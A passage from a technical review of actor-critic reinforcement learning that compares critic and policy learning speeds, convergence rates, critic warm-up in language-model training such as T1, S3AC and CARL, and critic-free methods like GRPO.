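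The agent also has to take many more steps than the number of samples counted in this analysis. Each sample must be independent of the others and come from the long-run behaviour of the current policy. To get one for the critic, the agent has to run the policy until its starting point no longer matters, then discard everything except the last step. A hospital robot, for example, would have to move around the building for a while to produce a single data point.

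### The best rates of 2025 and 2026

A slope near zero does not guarantee a good policy, so exponents for the slope and for the reward can't be compared directly. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, give the conversion for lookup tables, where the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the slope. Keeping the shortfall below ε therefore means keeping the squared slope below about ε², so a rate of ε^−2 for the squared slope becomes (ε²)^−2, or ε^−4, for the reward. The constant can be very large because it grows when the policy gives the best action a low probability.

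| Result | Critic's speed advantage | What falls below ε | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | grows like t^1/5 | squared slope | ε^−2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, for PPO | grows | shortfall in reward | ε^−4 |
| Fu and colleagues | larger for longer runs | shortfall in reward | ε^−4, or ε^−2 with reused data |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | fixed | squared slope | ε^−2 |
| Kumar and colleagues | fixed | shortfall in reward | ε^−2 |

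Kumar and colleagues reached ε^−2 for the shortfall itself, using step sizes proportional to 1/√k for both the critic and the policy at update k. The previous best for a single timescale was ε^−3. No algorithm can do better than ε^−2 in this setting, so a widening gap between the two step sizes cannot improve the exponent here.

Their improvement came from reducing the critic's noise. Without noise reduction, both parts needed steps that shrink like k^−2/3, which slowed learning. Kumar and colleagues update the critic with a running average h of its corrections:

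h(k) = u(k) + (1 − ν(k)) [h(k−1) − û(k)]

u(k) and û(k) are corrections for the same sample, but u(k) uses the current estimates and policy while û(k) uses the previous ones. Subtracting û(k) removes the part of the average that has gone out of date. The sample comes from a buffer that holds the most recent fixed fraction of all experience so far, so the mix of data changes slowly even while the policy changes. The weight ν(k) shrinks like 1/k, faster than either step size. The actor and critic share a single timescale, but the method relies on a slower process that averages the critic's corrections.

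The proof assumes lookup tables, thorough exploration, and a buffer that grows with the length of the run. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on small random problems, such as one with 10 states and 5 actions, where it beat the version without averaging. They expect a moderate, fixed-size buffer to work in practice.

For continuous states and actions, *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (2025) proves convergence to the best policy at a rate of ε^−2 for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic. The critic's step size is 1/√T and the policy's is c/√T, again with a small constant c.

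*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for the ordinary two-timescale method. It proves that after some number of updates n₀, the policy's parameters enter a region around the optimum and, with high probability, stay there. This partly answers the complaint that convergence theorems don't describe the path the parameters take. However, the radius of the region shrinks only like n₀^−1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates, and the bound doesn't cover behaviour before n₀. Panda and Bhatnagar call this a "safe region", but they mean only that the parameters are close to the best ones for the given reward.

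The proof also assumes that the reward is a strongly concave function of the policy's parameters, shaped like a single smooth hill. This is rarely true, even of small problems. In experiments on three standard tasks, the distance to the optimum fell steadily, but Panda and Bhatnagar had to estimate that optimum by averaging long runs of the same algorithm. The experiments are therefore a better test of whether runs agree with each other than of whether they find the best policy.

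### Letting the policy learn faster

All these methods keep the usual order or give both parts similar step sizes. Bhatnagar and colleagues reversed the order, putting the policy on the fast timescale and the critic on the slow one, and called the result a critic-actor algorithm. It imitates value iteration, a classic alternative to policy iteration.

Value iteration never works out the full value of a policy. It starts from any estimates and repeatedly replaces each one with the best result available one step ahead:

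V(s) ← max over a of [r + γV(s′)]

In the hospital example, the robot could take a slow lift worth 0.60 or a fast lift worth 0.80 from the lobby, and from the corridor it could go to the lobby or take a ramp worth 0.70. Suppose both estimates start at 0. In the first round, the lobby's estimate rises to 0.80, the value of the fast lift. The corridor's estimate rises only to 0.70, the value of the ramp, because the lobby's estimate was still 0 when the round began. In the second round, going to the lobby is worth 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, so the corridor's estimate rises to 0.79 and the robot switches from the ramp to the lobby. The estimates don't change after that. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever policy the estimates imply.

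The critic-actor method resembles Q-learning, but it learns a policy instead of computing an exact maximum over actions at every update, which is useful when that maximum is difficult to compute. While the values are nearly constant, the fast policy moves towards the actions that look best under them. The slow critic then takes a small step towards the values those actions imply, which is a small step of value iteration. A slow critic need not mislead the policy here, because its estimates are a provisional guess at the best values, and the policy is learning the best action under that guess. In policy iteration, by contrast, the critic has to track the value of the current policy, so its estimates are wrong if they lag behind.

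Bhatnagar and colleagues proved convergence for lookup tables. They keep each policy parameter between −θ₀ and θ₀ so that the policy can't become deterministic. If θ₀ is large enough, the final values come as close to the best ones as desired. They also compared both orders on grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells. The table gives averages over five runs of 100 million steps. Value error is the distance between the critic's estimates and the values of the best policy, summed over all states, so it is naturally larger in larger grids.

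| Setting | Value error, critic faster | Value error, policy faster | Reward, critic faster | Reward, policy faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 states, schedule 1 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 states, schedule 2 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 states, schedule 3 | 80.9 | 21.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 400 states | 24.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| 10,000 states | 370 | 156 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| 1,000 states, linear critic | 2,826 | 2,825 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
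| 10,000 states, neural critic | 8,029 | 7,900 | 77.3 | 76.9 |

With lookup tables, updating the policy faster than the value estimates sometimes came with a much lower value error, depending on the step-size schedule. Rewards were almost the same in both orders, never differing by more than 0.7, and running times were similar. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". Most of their schedules did not meet every condition of their theorem, but both orders also did well in additional runs with schedules that did.

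Reversing the order loses the guarantee that linear critics have when the policy is updated slowly, because the maximum in value iteration makes the problem nonlinear. Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that this matters less now that most critics are neural networks, which lack that guarantee in either order.

### How reversed are the reversed methods?

*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extended the reversed method to linear critics. They proved that the critic's mean squared error falls below ε after about ε^−(2+δ) samples, for any δ > 0. For example, policy step sizes of t^−0.5 and critic step sizes of t^−0.51 require about ε^−2.08 samples.

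The ε^−2.5 of Wu and colleagues, which this appears to improve on, refers to the policy's slope. For the critic's error alone, their bounds would also allow ε^−2, with critic steps of t^−1/2 and policy steps of t^−3/4, although the policy would then learn very slowly. The advantage of the reversed method is that it gives a good bound for both parts at once. However, its policy bound concerns the average update computed from the current critic, an update that matches the true slope only as far as the critic is accurate.

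*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025), by the same two researchers, removes the δ. It uses step sizes of √(log t)/√t for the policy and 1/√t for the critic. The ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's still grows without limit, but slowly enough that the exponent of ε in the sample complexity stays at −2.

These separations are tiny in practice. Step sizes of t^−0.5 and t^−0.51 differ by a factor of t^0.01, which is 1.15 after a million updates. The square root of the logarithm of t is only 3.7 after a million updates and 4.6 after a billion. In a run of realistic length, the constants in front of the step sizes matter more than their exponents. The proofs are evidence that a policy can learn at roughly the critic's pace or slightly faster, but they don't establish good rates for a policy that learns a hundred times faster.

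Panda and Bhatnagar stress that a gap between timescales, however small, allows a proof of convergence with probability 1, which single-timescale methods lack. The proof also requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. Steps proportional to 1/√t fail this condition. Steps that shrink slightly faster satisfy it, but they make the exponent in the rate slightly worse than 2, so the exact rate of ε^−2 and the stronger guarantee require different step sizes. Single-timescale methods can still converge without such a proof, as the two-equation example did at a fixed ratio of 4.

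The 2024 proof relies on a smoothness condition that softmax policies do not meet, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Softmax is the usual way to turn scores into action probabilities. The 2025 paper weakens that condition but adds another that, as printed, no policy with more than one parameter can satisfy. It requires each state-action pair to provide information about every direction in parameter space, but one pair can inform only one direction. Presumably the condition should apply to an average over states and actions.

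In experiments on small standard tasks, a reversed method scored best in most settings, usually by less than the variation between runs. On the pendulum task in the 2024 paper, for instance, the reversed method scored −6.30 and the ordinary one −6.45, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.32. The exception was one of the three tasks with linear approximation in the 2025 paper, where a method in the ordinary order scored best.

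### Leader and follower

If the usual order is viewed as a Stackelberg game, the slow policy is the leader and the fast critic is the follower. Reversing the speeds swaps these roles, so the policy adjusts to the best actions under the critic's current values.

A textbook example from economics illustrates the leader's advantage. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output, and have no production costs. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm leads by choosing its output x first, the other responds by producing (12 − x)/2. The leader then does best by producing 6, which earns it 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9.

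At an output of 4 each, neither firm gains from a small change if the other stands still. The leader gains only because more output from it makes the follower produce less. A leader that learns by following a slope therefore has to include the follower's reaction in that slope. Hong and colleagues give the general formula:

slope = ∂f/∂x + (dy*/dx)(∂f/∂y)

Here f is the leader's objective and y*(x) is the follower's best response to x. For the firms, the first term is 0 at an output of 4, and the second is (−½)(−4) = 2, so the leader should produce more. The slope estimated at the follower's current position is accurate only if the follower has nearly finished responding, so the follower needs the larger steps.

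The firms earn different amounts when the order changes because their interests conflict. A critic's only objective is accuracy, so it has no such conflict with the policy. With lookup tables, both orders end close to the best policy and its values, by different routes. With a limited critic or a policy that can get stuck at a local optimum, the route may also affect where learning ends.

### Does the critic have to be faster?

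For an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic must keep its errors small enough that the policy's response to them does not make them grow. This is more accurate than "the critic must be faster", which is too strong as a general rule. The ratio does not have to grow, and the best known exponents come from methods that keep it fixed or nearly so. But the fixed-ratio proofs do not cover every ratio. Olshevsky and Gharesifard need c to be small enough for their problem, and the two-equation example diverged when both parts learned at the same speed.

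The speeds of two learning rules cannot always be swapped. In the two-equation example, the policy follows dθ/dt = b(2θ − 3w). If the estimate w is held fixed, the term 2θ drives the policy away from its rest point ever faster, so making the policy the fast component guarantees divergence. The critic-actor method avoids this because its policy parameters have fixed limits and because, when the values are fixed, the policy can settle on the actions with the highest estimated values. Raising the policy's learning rate in an existing program makes the policy learn as fast as in a critic-actor method, but does not necessarily give it these properties.

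### What deep networks break

Most of these rates depend on the critic being a lookup table or linear in fixed features. If the features are not redundant and the agent explores enough, the critic has one correct setting for each policy, and its average update moves it towards that setting. A deep network learns its features during training, so it has neither guarantee. Fu and colleagues extend their result to deep networks, but only to very wide ones whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. Such networks behave almost like linear models, whereas the parameters of most useful networks move further during training.

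Many of the proofs also assume uniform mixing: the influence of the agent's starting point fades exponentially fast under every policy it might try. Konda and Tsitsiklis needed a similar condition. Even when the condition holds, if a policy rarely takes the agent out of one ward, that influence may fade so slowly that the bound becomes useless. Larger networks do not remove this problem, because it comes from the environment and how the agent explores.

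Finally, every one of these results assumes a fixed reward. If people retrain the reward model during training, the correct values change even while the policy stands still. In the simplified small-gain argument, this adds a term R to the critic's error:

D ≤ B + R + qG

G ≤ (A + pB + pR)/(1 − pq)

A and B fade as training continues, but R persists as long as the reward keeps changing at the same pace. A critic that is fast enough for a fixed reward may therefore be too slow for a changing one, even if the policy learns no faster.

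## Experiments with faster value estimates

Since most convergence proofs don't cover deep networks, engineers have to find out by experiment how much faster the critic should learn than the policy. They can give the critic larger steps, update it more times on the same experience, or start training it before the policy begins to change. The results mostly favour an accurate critic, but a critic that learns faster is not always more accurate. In one experiment, the critic improved greatly while the policy's reward stayed flat.

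### Tuning a pump controller

In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 33,000 experiments on a simulated pump, which they built using data from a drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. The plant cleans its filters by pumping water back through them, and the flow should reach a target rate quickly without overshooting. The agent chooses the three gains of a conventional controller. These gains set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error in the flow, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller then runs the pump for 55 simulated seconds, and the agent gets a reward between −1 and 0, depending on how closely the flow followed the target.

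Most combinations of the three gains do badly. The good ones lie in a narrow region, and changing one gain changes the best settings of the other two. In most of the algorithms that Shah and colleagues compared, the critic is a small neural network that predicts the reward for any combination of gains. The policy moves towards gains with a high predicted reward, so it moves to the wrong place if the predictions are wrong.

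The default method in these experiments varies how much the critic trains at each step. After each trial, and before the policy changes, the critic trains on random batches of up to 512 past results until its mean squared error on a batch is at most 0.001 or it has made 100 updates. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 on a reward scale one unit wide. The threshold has to stay above the squared error that comes from noise in the rewards. The random noise added to each reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, which contributes 0.0001 to the squared error. With a threshold below that, the critic would use all 100 updates nearly every time or memorise the noise.

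The usual alternative to the adaptive rule is a fixed number of critic updates per step. Shah and colleagues compared the two using ten policy updates per step. They measured the spread of rewards, relative to the average reward, across ten runs that differed only in their random seed. A single fixed critic update gave lower average rewards and a larger relative spread than the adaptive rule. The spread was about 11 times as large for Gaussian policies, which draw each gain from a bell curve and clip it to the permitted range. It was about 5 times as large for beta policies, which draw from a distribution that lies entirely inside the range.

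In the setting that failed, the policy made ten updates for each critic update. With 10 or 100 fixed critic updates, the results came much closer to those of the adaptive rule. Shah and colleagues call the results comparable in their main text, but in a figure caption they rate the fixed settings as worse in most cases. Either way, the critic needed roughly as many updates as the policy, and there is little evidence that it needed ten times as many. The adaptive rule's practical advantage is that an engineer doesn't have to know the right number of critic updates beforehand. It did worse than the fixed settings only with beta policies that made a single update per step, where both methods did poorly.

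Other changes that made the critic more accurate, or the policy less dependent on it, also made the runs more consistent. A critic with 256 units per layer instead of 64 reduced the spread at every learning rate. Replacing part of the critic's prediction in the policy update with the reward the agent observed also reduced the spread. A 30% weight on the observed reward recovered most of the lost performance, and 90% gave the best results. PPO, which needs no critic of this kind on a task with a single decision, was among the most reliable algorithms. None of these changes makes the critic learn faster, so its accuracy seems to matter more here than its speed.

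### When both parts take large steps

Shah and colleagues also tested two ways of speeding up policy learning. Starting from equal learning rates for the policy and the critic, they multiplied either the policy's step size or its number of updates by 3, 10 and 30. For beta policies, the two methods gave almost identical results. For Gaussian policies, they agreed only at the lower critic learning rates. When the critic's learning rate was 0.03, multiplying the policy's step size by 10 or more made the reward collapse, while multiplying the number of updates by the same factor left it fairly stable.

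The ratio of the two step sizes can't explain this collapse on its own, because the same ratio caused no collapse at the lower learning rates. Shah and colleagues attribute it to large updates in both networks at once. The earlier two-equation example could not show this effect because its components changed continuously. With discrete steps, even a single estimate with a fixed target can diverge. The rule w ← w + a(target − w) multiplies the error by 1 − a at each step, so with a = 2.5 an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. Slowing the other component would not prevent this, because the estimate's own steps are too large.

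Many small updates are probably safer than one large update because each one uses a newly calculated direction, but they can still make results less consistent. With Gaussian policies, going from 1 to 30 policy updates per step raised the spread between runs about fourfold for one algorithm and doubled it for two others, with little change in average reward. The same increase improved beta policies and made them more consistent. How fast a policy should learn therefore depends on its type of distribution, even when the task and the critic stay the same.

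### What the pump leaves out

The pump task is a bandit, meaning that each trial starts afresh and a choice of gains affects only that trial's reward. The reward for a given choice doesn't depend on the policy, so the critic's target stays fixed as the policy changes, old data remain correct, and there is no tracking lag. Unlike in temporal-difference learning, the critic never learns from its own predictions. The pump experiments therefore show how much an inaccurate critic harms a policy, but not how well a critic keeps up with a changing one.

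Shah and colleagues expect the adaptive rule to help in tasks with many steps too, but they warn that the error it monitors would be a less direct sign of accuracy there. For example, suppose a delivery robot's trip takes 1,000 steps and ends with a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. The critic's temporal-difference error is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1, so the mean squared error is 0.001. That is low enough to stop training, although the critic has learned nothing. They also expect a policy that makes many updates per step to need more from its critic in many-step tasks, because the critic's target moves faster.

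### Explained variance in a terminal agent

In language-model training, value estimates have to track a moving target, because a half-finished answer is worth more as the model gets better at finishing it. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that Tencent trained to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Automatic tests check the finished work. The model learns with PPO and a critic that is a second full-sized copy of the network. Each batch contains only one attempt per task, so the training can't compare attempts at the same task, and the critic provides the only estimate of how well an attempt should have gone.

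Yang and colleagues judge the critic by its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

G is the return of an attempt and V is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0. A negative score means the critic's errors vary more than the returns, so subtracting its predictions adds noise to the advantages.

A critic that started without separate training had an initial explained variance of −33.6. Its errors had 34.6 times the variance of the returns, so the policy would need roughly 35 times as many attempts to average out the noise as it would with a constant in place of the critic. Explained variance was negative in 30 of the 58 steps that Yang and colleagues logged. In the run that produced T1, the critic had a warm-up first, and its explained variance never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. At 0.8,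 the advantages have a fifth of the variance they would have with a constant.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up, because the two runs also differed in other ways. They used different tasks. The run with the untrained critic started from the original base model and used a pass-or-fail reward, while the later run started from a model that had already had supervised training and used a reward that counted individual tests. Yang and colleagues report that the first run also produced the critic loaded in the second, so the two curves are more like early and late stages of one critic's training than a controlled experiment. They do show that what a critic has learned can transfer to a new policy and a new reward after only two rounds of recalibration.

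Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic whose predictions are all 5 too high can still score a perfect 1. Such a critic would make every attempt look worse than expected.

### A better critic and a flat reward

Before the main run, Yang and colleagues tried different learning rates on a smaller model with 27 billion parameters. When the critic's learning rate was 10 times the policy's, explained variance was −39. Raising the ratio to 20 brought it to 0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. They report that with a higher critic learning rate, explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50.

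The ratio in the final run is uncertain. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that the critic trained at 30 times the policy's learning rate, but the rates they give later are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy, a ratio of 15.

More importantly, the reward stayed flat at all three ratios, even though the critic learned to predict returns much better. Yang and colleagues concluded that the pass-or-fail reward was the problem, because the model could complete few of the hard tasks and every failed attempt received the same score of 0.

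Under T1's settings, the advantage of each action is the attempt's final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. If every attempt at a task fails, an accurate critic predicts 0, so every advantage is 0. An inaccurate critic would change the policy, but only at random. Improving the critic removes those random changes, but it can't help the policy learn the difference between a failed attempt that found the fault and one that never opened the right file, because both receive the same reward.

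Yang and colleagues changed the reward to the number of tests an attempt passes, divided by 20. An attempt that passes seven tests but fails the task as a whole earns 0.35 instead of 0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks not used in training, the pass-or-fail run had peaked at 47.2%. Runs with the new reward reached 59.9% when trained on one set of tasks and 64.0% when trained on a more carefully selected set. Those runs also had a warmed-up critic and started from a better model, which scored 49.4% before any reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment that changes only the reward.

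They also suggest that the policy makes its largest useful gains only after the critic becomes accurate, because the score rose to 61.8% at step 70 and to 64.0% at step 110, when explained variance was highest. This evidence is weak, since almost everything that improves during training is at its best near the end. The largest jump between evaluations, from 49.4% to 56.2%, came in the first ten steps.

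A more informative reward can also cause new problems. In the 27-billion-parameter runs, a reward based on the number of tests passed led the agent to prolong its attempts in order to pass more of them, and the number of turns grew out of control. A critic can predict the returns of such a policy well, so explained variance would not reveal the problem.

### When critic errors become wrong lessons

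How much a poor critic harms the policy depends on how the training method uses it. The usual formula for the advantage, with no discounting, adds up the critic's surprises from the current step onwards:

A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Each δ is the reward at that step plus the change in the critic's prediction. The setting λ, a number between 0 and 1, is unrelated to the rest point λ(θ) in the convergence theorem. With λ = 1, as in T1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus the current prediction. Errors in that prediction make the updates noisier but do not change their average direction, because the prediction doesn't depend on which action the policy takes next. With λ = 0, the advantage of a step is the change in the critic's prediction, so the critic's mistakes directly affect what the policy learns.

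Suppose a new critic happens to predict 0 at the start of an answer and 0.1 more after each of the first four steps, regardless of their content. The fifth step ends the answer, which is wrong and earns 0. With λ = 0, each of the first four steps has an advantage of 0.1 and the last has an advantage of −0.4, so the policy learns to repeat four steps that did no good. This systematic error, which comes from the critic's starting values, is called initialisation bias.

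Long answers make the problem worse. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the advantage of a word 200 steps before the end, so nearly all of that word's credit comes from the critic. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes VC-PPO, which addresses both difficulties. According to *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), VC-PPO first trains the critic on answers from the fixed initial policy, then uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. With λ = 1 for the critic, the final reward is the target at every point in the answer, so the critic's early errors don't enter its own training targets.

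Shen and colleagues use the same separation in S3AC, their method for training language models to reason. The critic has λ = 1. For the policy, λ rises with the length T of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T)

Over T steps, this value of λ reduces the weight of the final reward to about e^(−1/1.5), or 51%, however long the answer is. The final reward therefore has about half its full weight at the first word, and the critic's estimates make up the rest.

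### A head start on the right answers

A critic estimates the value of a particular policy, which suggests pretraining it on the behaviour of the policy that is about to be trained. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a policy that has learned to imitate an expert. Because the imitation is imperfect, the imitator's returns may differ from the expert's, so the critic should probably be pretrained on fresh attempts by the imitator. If an expert driver delivers 95% of parcels and the imitator 70%, a critic trained on the expert's trips starts out 0.25 too high.

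Shen and colleagues found a reason to train the critic on answers from other policies as well as the initial one. Before reinforcement learning, only 5.0% of their 35-billion-parameter model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) were correct. After 1,600 policy updates, 61.8% were. A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers sees few correct long ones, so it may learn to predict that long answers will be wrong. It would then give low value estimates to the correct long answers that the policy has to learn to write.

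Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on answers from policies of different strengths and another on answers from the initial policy alone. The critic with the broader data had a higher explained variance early in training, but the gap narrowed as the other critic learned from new answers. After 1,600 policy updates, the average score on seven benchmarks was 80.78 with the broader critic and 79.86 with the narrower one. The broader critic was also pretrained on five times as many answers and nearly ten times as much text, so the variety of its data may explain only part of this fairly small difference.

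The two findings are compatible if the critic keeps learning. Data from other policies shows it situations that the initial policy rarely reaches, and updates on new attempts correct its predictions for the current policy. During those later updates in S3AC, the critic has five times the policy's learning rate and goes through each batch twice, while the policy goes through it once. Shen and colleagues cite two-timescale theory as their motivation, but their experiments vary the pretraining, not how much faster the critic learns than the policy.

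They also found that the nominal learning rate can be misleading. A new critic is usually a pretrained language model with a small untrained layer on top that turns the model's internal state into a single number. In the first ten updates, that layer accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the gradient, although it had only 2,048 parameters. Training code often shrinks the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the new layer also shrinks the update to the rest of the network. The gradient exceeded the common limit of 1 in 99.7% of updates, and a limit of 10 in 12.5%. The final prediction error was about the same with both limits, so the critics evidently had time to recover.

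Training a critic on fewer points from each answer can make it more useful. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics often give nearly flat predictions across an answer, even when the true chance of success changes sharply from one point to another. One cause is that neighbouring points are so similar that they produce almost the same update. Training the critic on just three well-separated points per answer made its predictions less flat and improved the policy across several sizes of Qwen3 model.

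### Training with and without a warm-up

Two further studies compare runs with and without a warm-up more directly than T1 does. *EVPO* (2026) uses language models on two small puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In one test, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy began to learn. In the other, both trained from the start, but for the first 25 or 50 steps the policy's updates used the batch's average return instead of the critic's predictions. Those steps covered the period when explained variance was negative.

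Both changes improved on ordinary PPO. The second is more informative because it neither gave the critic additional updates nor delayed the policy's updates. Its improvement came from keeping bad predictions out of the policy's updates. But the comparison used the same random seed for each pair of runs, so it provides little evidence of how much the benefit varies.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, studied language models that can search for information or run a calculation before they answer. Their method, CARL, divides each attempt into segments: tool requests, summaries of the results, and the final answer. At each segment boundary, the critic estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and a segment's advantage is the change in that estimate. The estimate rises after a useful search and falls after a summary that drops the crucial fact. This way of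 computing the advantage corresponds to λ = 0, where credit depends most directly on the critic.

CARL's critic shares most of its network with the policy, so an untrained critic's early updates can also do harm by changing the parameters that the policy uses. Kumar and colleagues train the critic for 1,800 to 2,400 steps before training the policy for 500. For this warm-up, they choose some questions that the model can answer from memory and some that it can't, and have it attempt both kinds with and without tools. For comparison, they warm up a second critic for the same number of steps on randomly chosen questions, and give a third no warm-up.

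The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. "Ranking" is the probability that the critic rates a question the model can answer from memory above one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Calibration error" is the typical gap between the critic's predicted chance of success and the actual one. The last column is for Search-R1 PPO, an existing method that assigns credit to each token and relies less directly on the critic.

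| Warm-up | Ranking | Calibration error | CARL, % correct | Search-R1 PPO, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.238 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| Random questions | 0.72 | 0.137 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Selected questions | 0.93 | 0.043 | 47.9 | 42.8 |

The warm-up added 8.7 points to CARL. About half of the gain came with random questions and the other half with selected ones, so the head start and the choice of data both mattered. Search-R1 PPO gained only 5.3 points, which fits the idea that methods that rely more on the critic gain more from a good one, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The exact split between data and head start is uncertain because the results without a warm-up and with random questions each come from a single run, while the best results average three. The overall pattern is less uncertain, since CARL also improved on MuSiQue, a harder question set that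 Kumar and colleagues kept out of training. It scored 21.5 there with no warm-up and 30.4 with the full one, and the smaller 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar improvement.

Relying on a well-trained critic improved results. In the smaller model, the average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 with λ = 0 and 40.9 with λ = 1. On the pump, the best results came from putting 90% of the weight on the observed reward. Differences between the tasks can explain these results. The pump's reward arrives immediately and has little noise, so the critic adds little. In a long attempt with several searches, the final outcome gives almost no information about which search helped, and an accurate critic can provide it.

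A warm-up isn't always necessary. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters and no warm-up could improve a policy with 8 billion. It did less well than a full-sized critic, but its pretrained knowledge of language was enough to make its predictions useful. Two small critics trained on different answers to the same questions did better.

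### Telling the two bottlenecks apart

A faster critic, or one that starts training before the policy, is most likely to help when explained variance is low or negative, when the policy gets many updates for each critic update, and when the training method relies heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions. The critic also needs attempts with different outcomes to learn from, which a pass-or-fail reward can sometimes provide. CARL used such a reward, and many questions had both successful and failed attempts, so the critic could learn which searches tended to come before a success and pass that information to the policy.

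When explained variance rises but the policy's results don't improve, as in the 27-billion-parameter runs, the reward is more likely than the critic to be the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the critic and policy separately, with explained variance for the critic and tests passed, tasks completed and results on new tasks for the policy. It also helps to check how much returns vary between attempts at the same task. If nearly every attempt gets the same score, even a perfect critic would give the policy almost no useful signal, and a larger critic step would only make the critic accurate sooner. Easier tasks or partial credit can help in that case.

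Even varied rewards that measure partial progress may never reach the critic. T1's training system starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest to save time. In one step that Yang and colleagues measured, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. Slow attempts often involve hard tasks, so some partial progress on those tasks never entered training.

### Training without a critic

Critic-free methods such as GRPO don't train a second network, so they need no critic warm-up and have no ratio between critic and policy learning rates to set. The average reward of GRPO's group of answers can't lag behind the policy as a critic can, because the current policy has just generated every answer in the group. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers moved to such methods because critics take a lot of compute and are often inaccurate when rewards are rare and answers are long.

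In exchange, the policy has to produce several answers to every prompt, and every word in an answer gets the same credit. The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. If it solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no success 92% of the time. With a critic, the policy can still learn something when every answer fails. In S3AC, long failed answers to easy prompts got clearly negative advantages, because the critic had predicted success, while long failed answers to hard prompts got advantages close to zero. T1's developers tried GRPO with their test-counting reward before they settled on PPO. The GRPO run scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% by step 10. Those two evaluations are too few to show how a longer GRPO run would have ended.

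S3AC provides a broader comparison. With several answers per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 with a critic and 76.4 with a version of GRPO. Part of the gap came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, since S3AC scored 79.0 without that step. A 397-billion-parameter model trained without that step averaged 87.3 with a critic and 85.1 without one. With only one answer per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9 with a critic, while the better of two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4 and then declined. On one of the small models, though, a critic-free method was slightly ahead, at 30.4 against 29.8. Each policy update also took 27% to 40% longer with the critic.

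The case for a critic is strongest when attempts are long or impractical to repeat, but developers still have to choose how fast it learns relative to the policy. For short answers that a program can check easily, the average reward across a group of answers may work as well as a critic and have fewer ways to fail.

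## Methods that slow the policy

Engineers can also widen the gap in speed between critic and policy by slowing the policy and leaving the critic unchanged. Some methods limit how far the policy moves in one update, and others limit how often it updates. Slow-moving copies of the networks can also stabilize the targets the agent learns from. Most of these methods predate 2025. Newer experiments mostly test whether they work as assumed, with mixed results.

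### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Ordinary policy iteration switches to the improved policy all at once, which is safe when the values are exact. Kakade and Langford (2002) point out in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that this can make the agent worse when the values are approximate. If the critic is wrong by at most ε in any state, the policy that looks best by its estimates may be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε when γ = 0.99.

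Their method, conservative policy iteration, moves only a fraction α of the way from the old policy π to the new one, π′:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

Suppose the hospital robot's new policy makes better choices in the corridors it uses now and worse ones in a basement it rarely enters. The new policy looks good on average because the average is taken over the states that the old policy visits. If the robot switches completely, it may spend most of its time in the basement. With α = 0.01, it follows the new policy on one decision in a hundred and mostly stays where the average still applies. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that, in general, the values of one policy are a good guide to another policy's performance when both lead to similar states.

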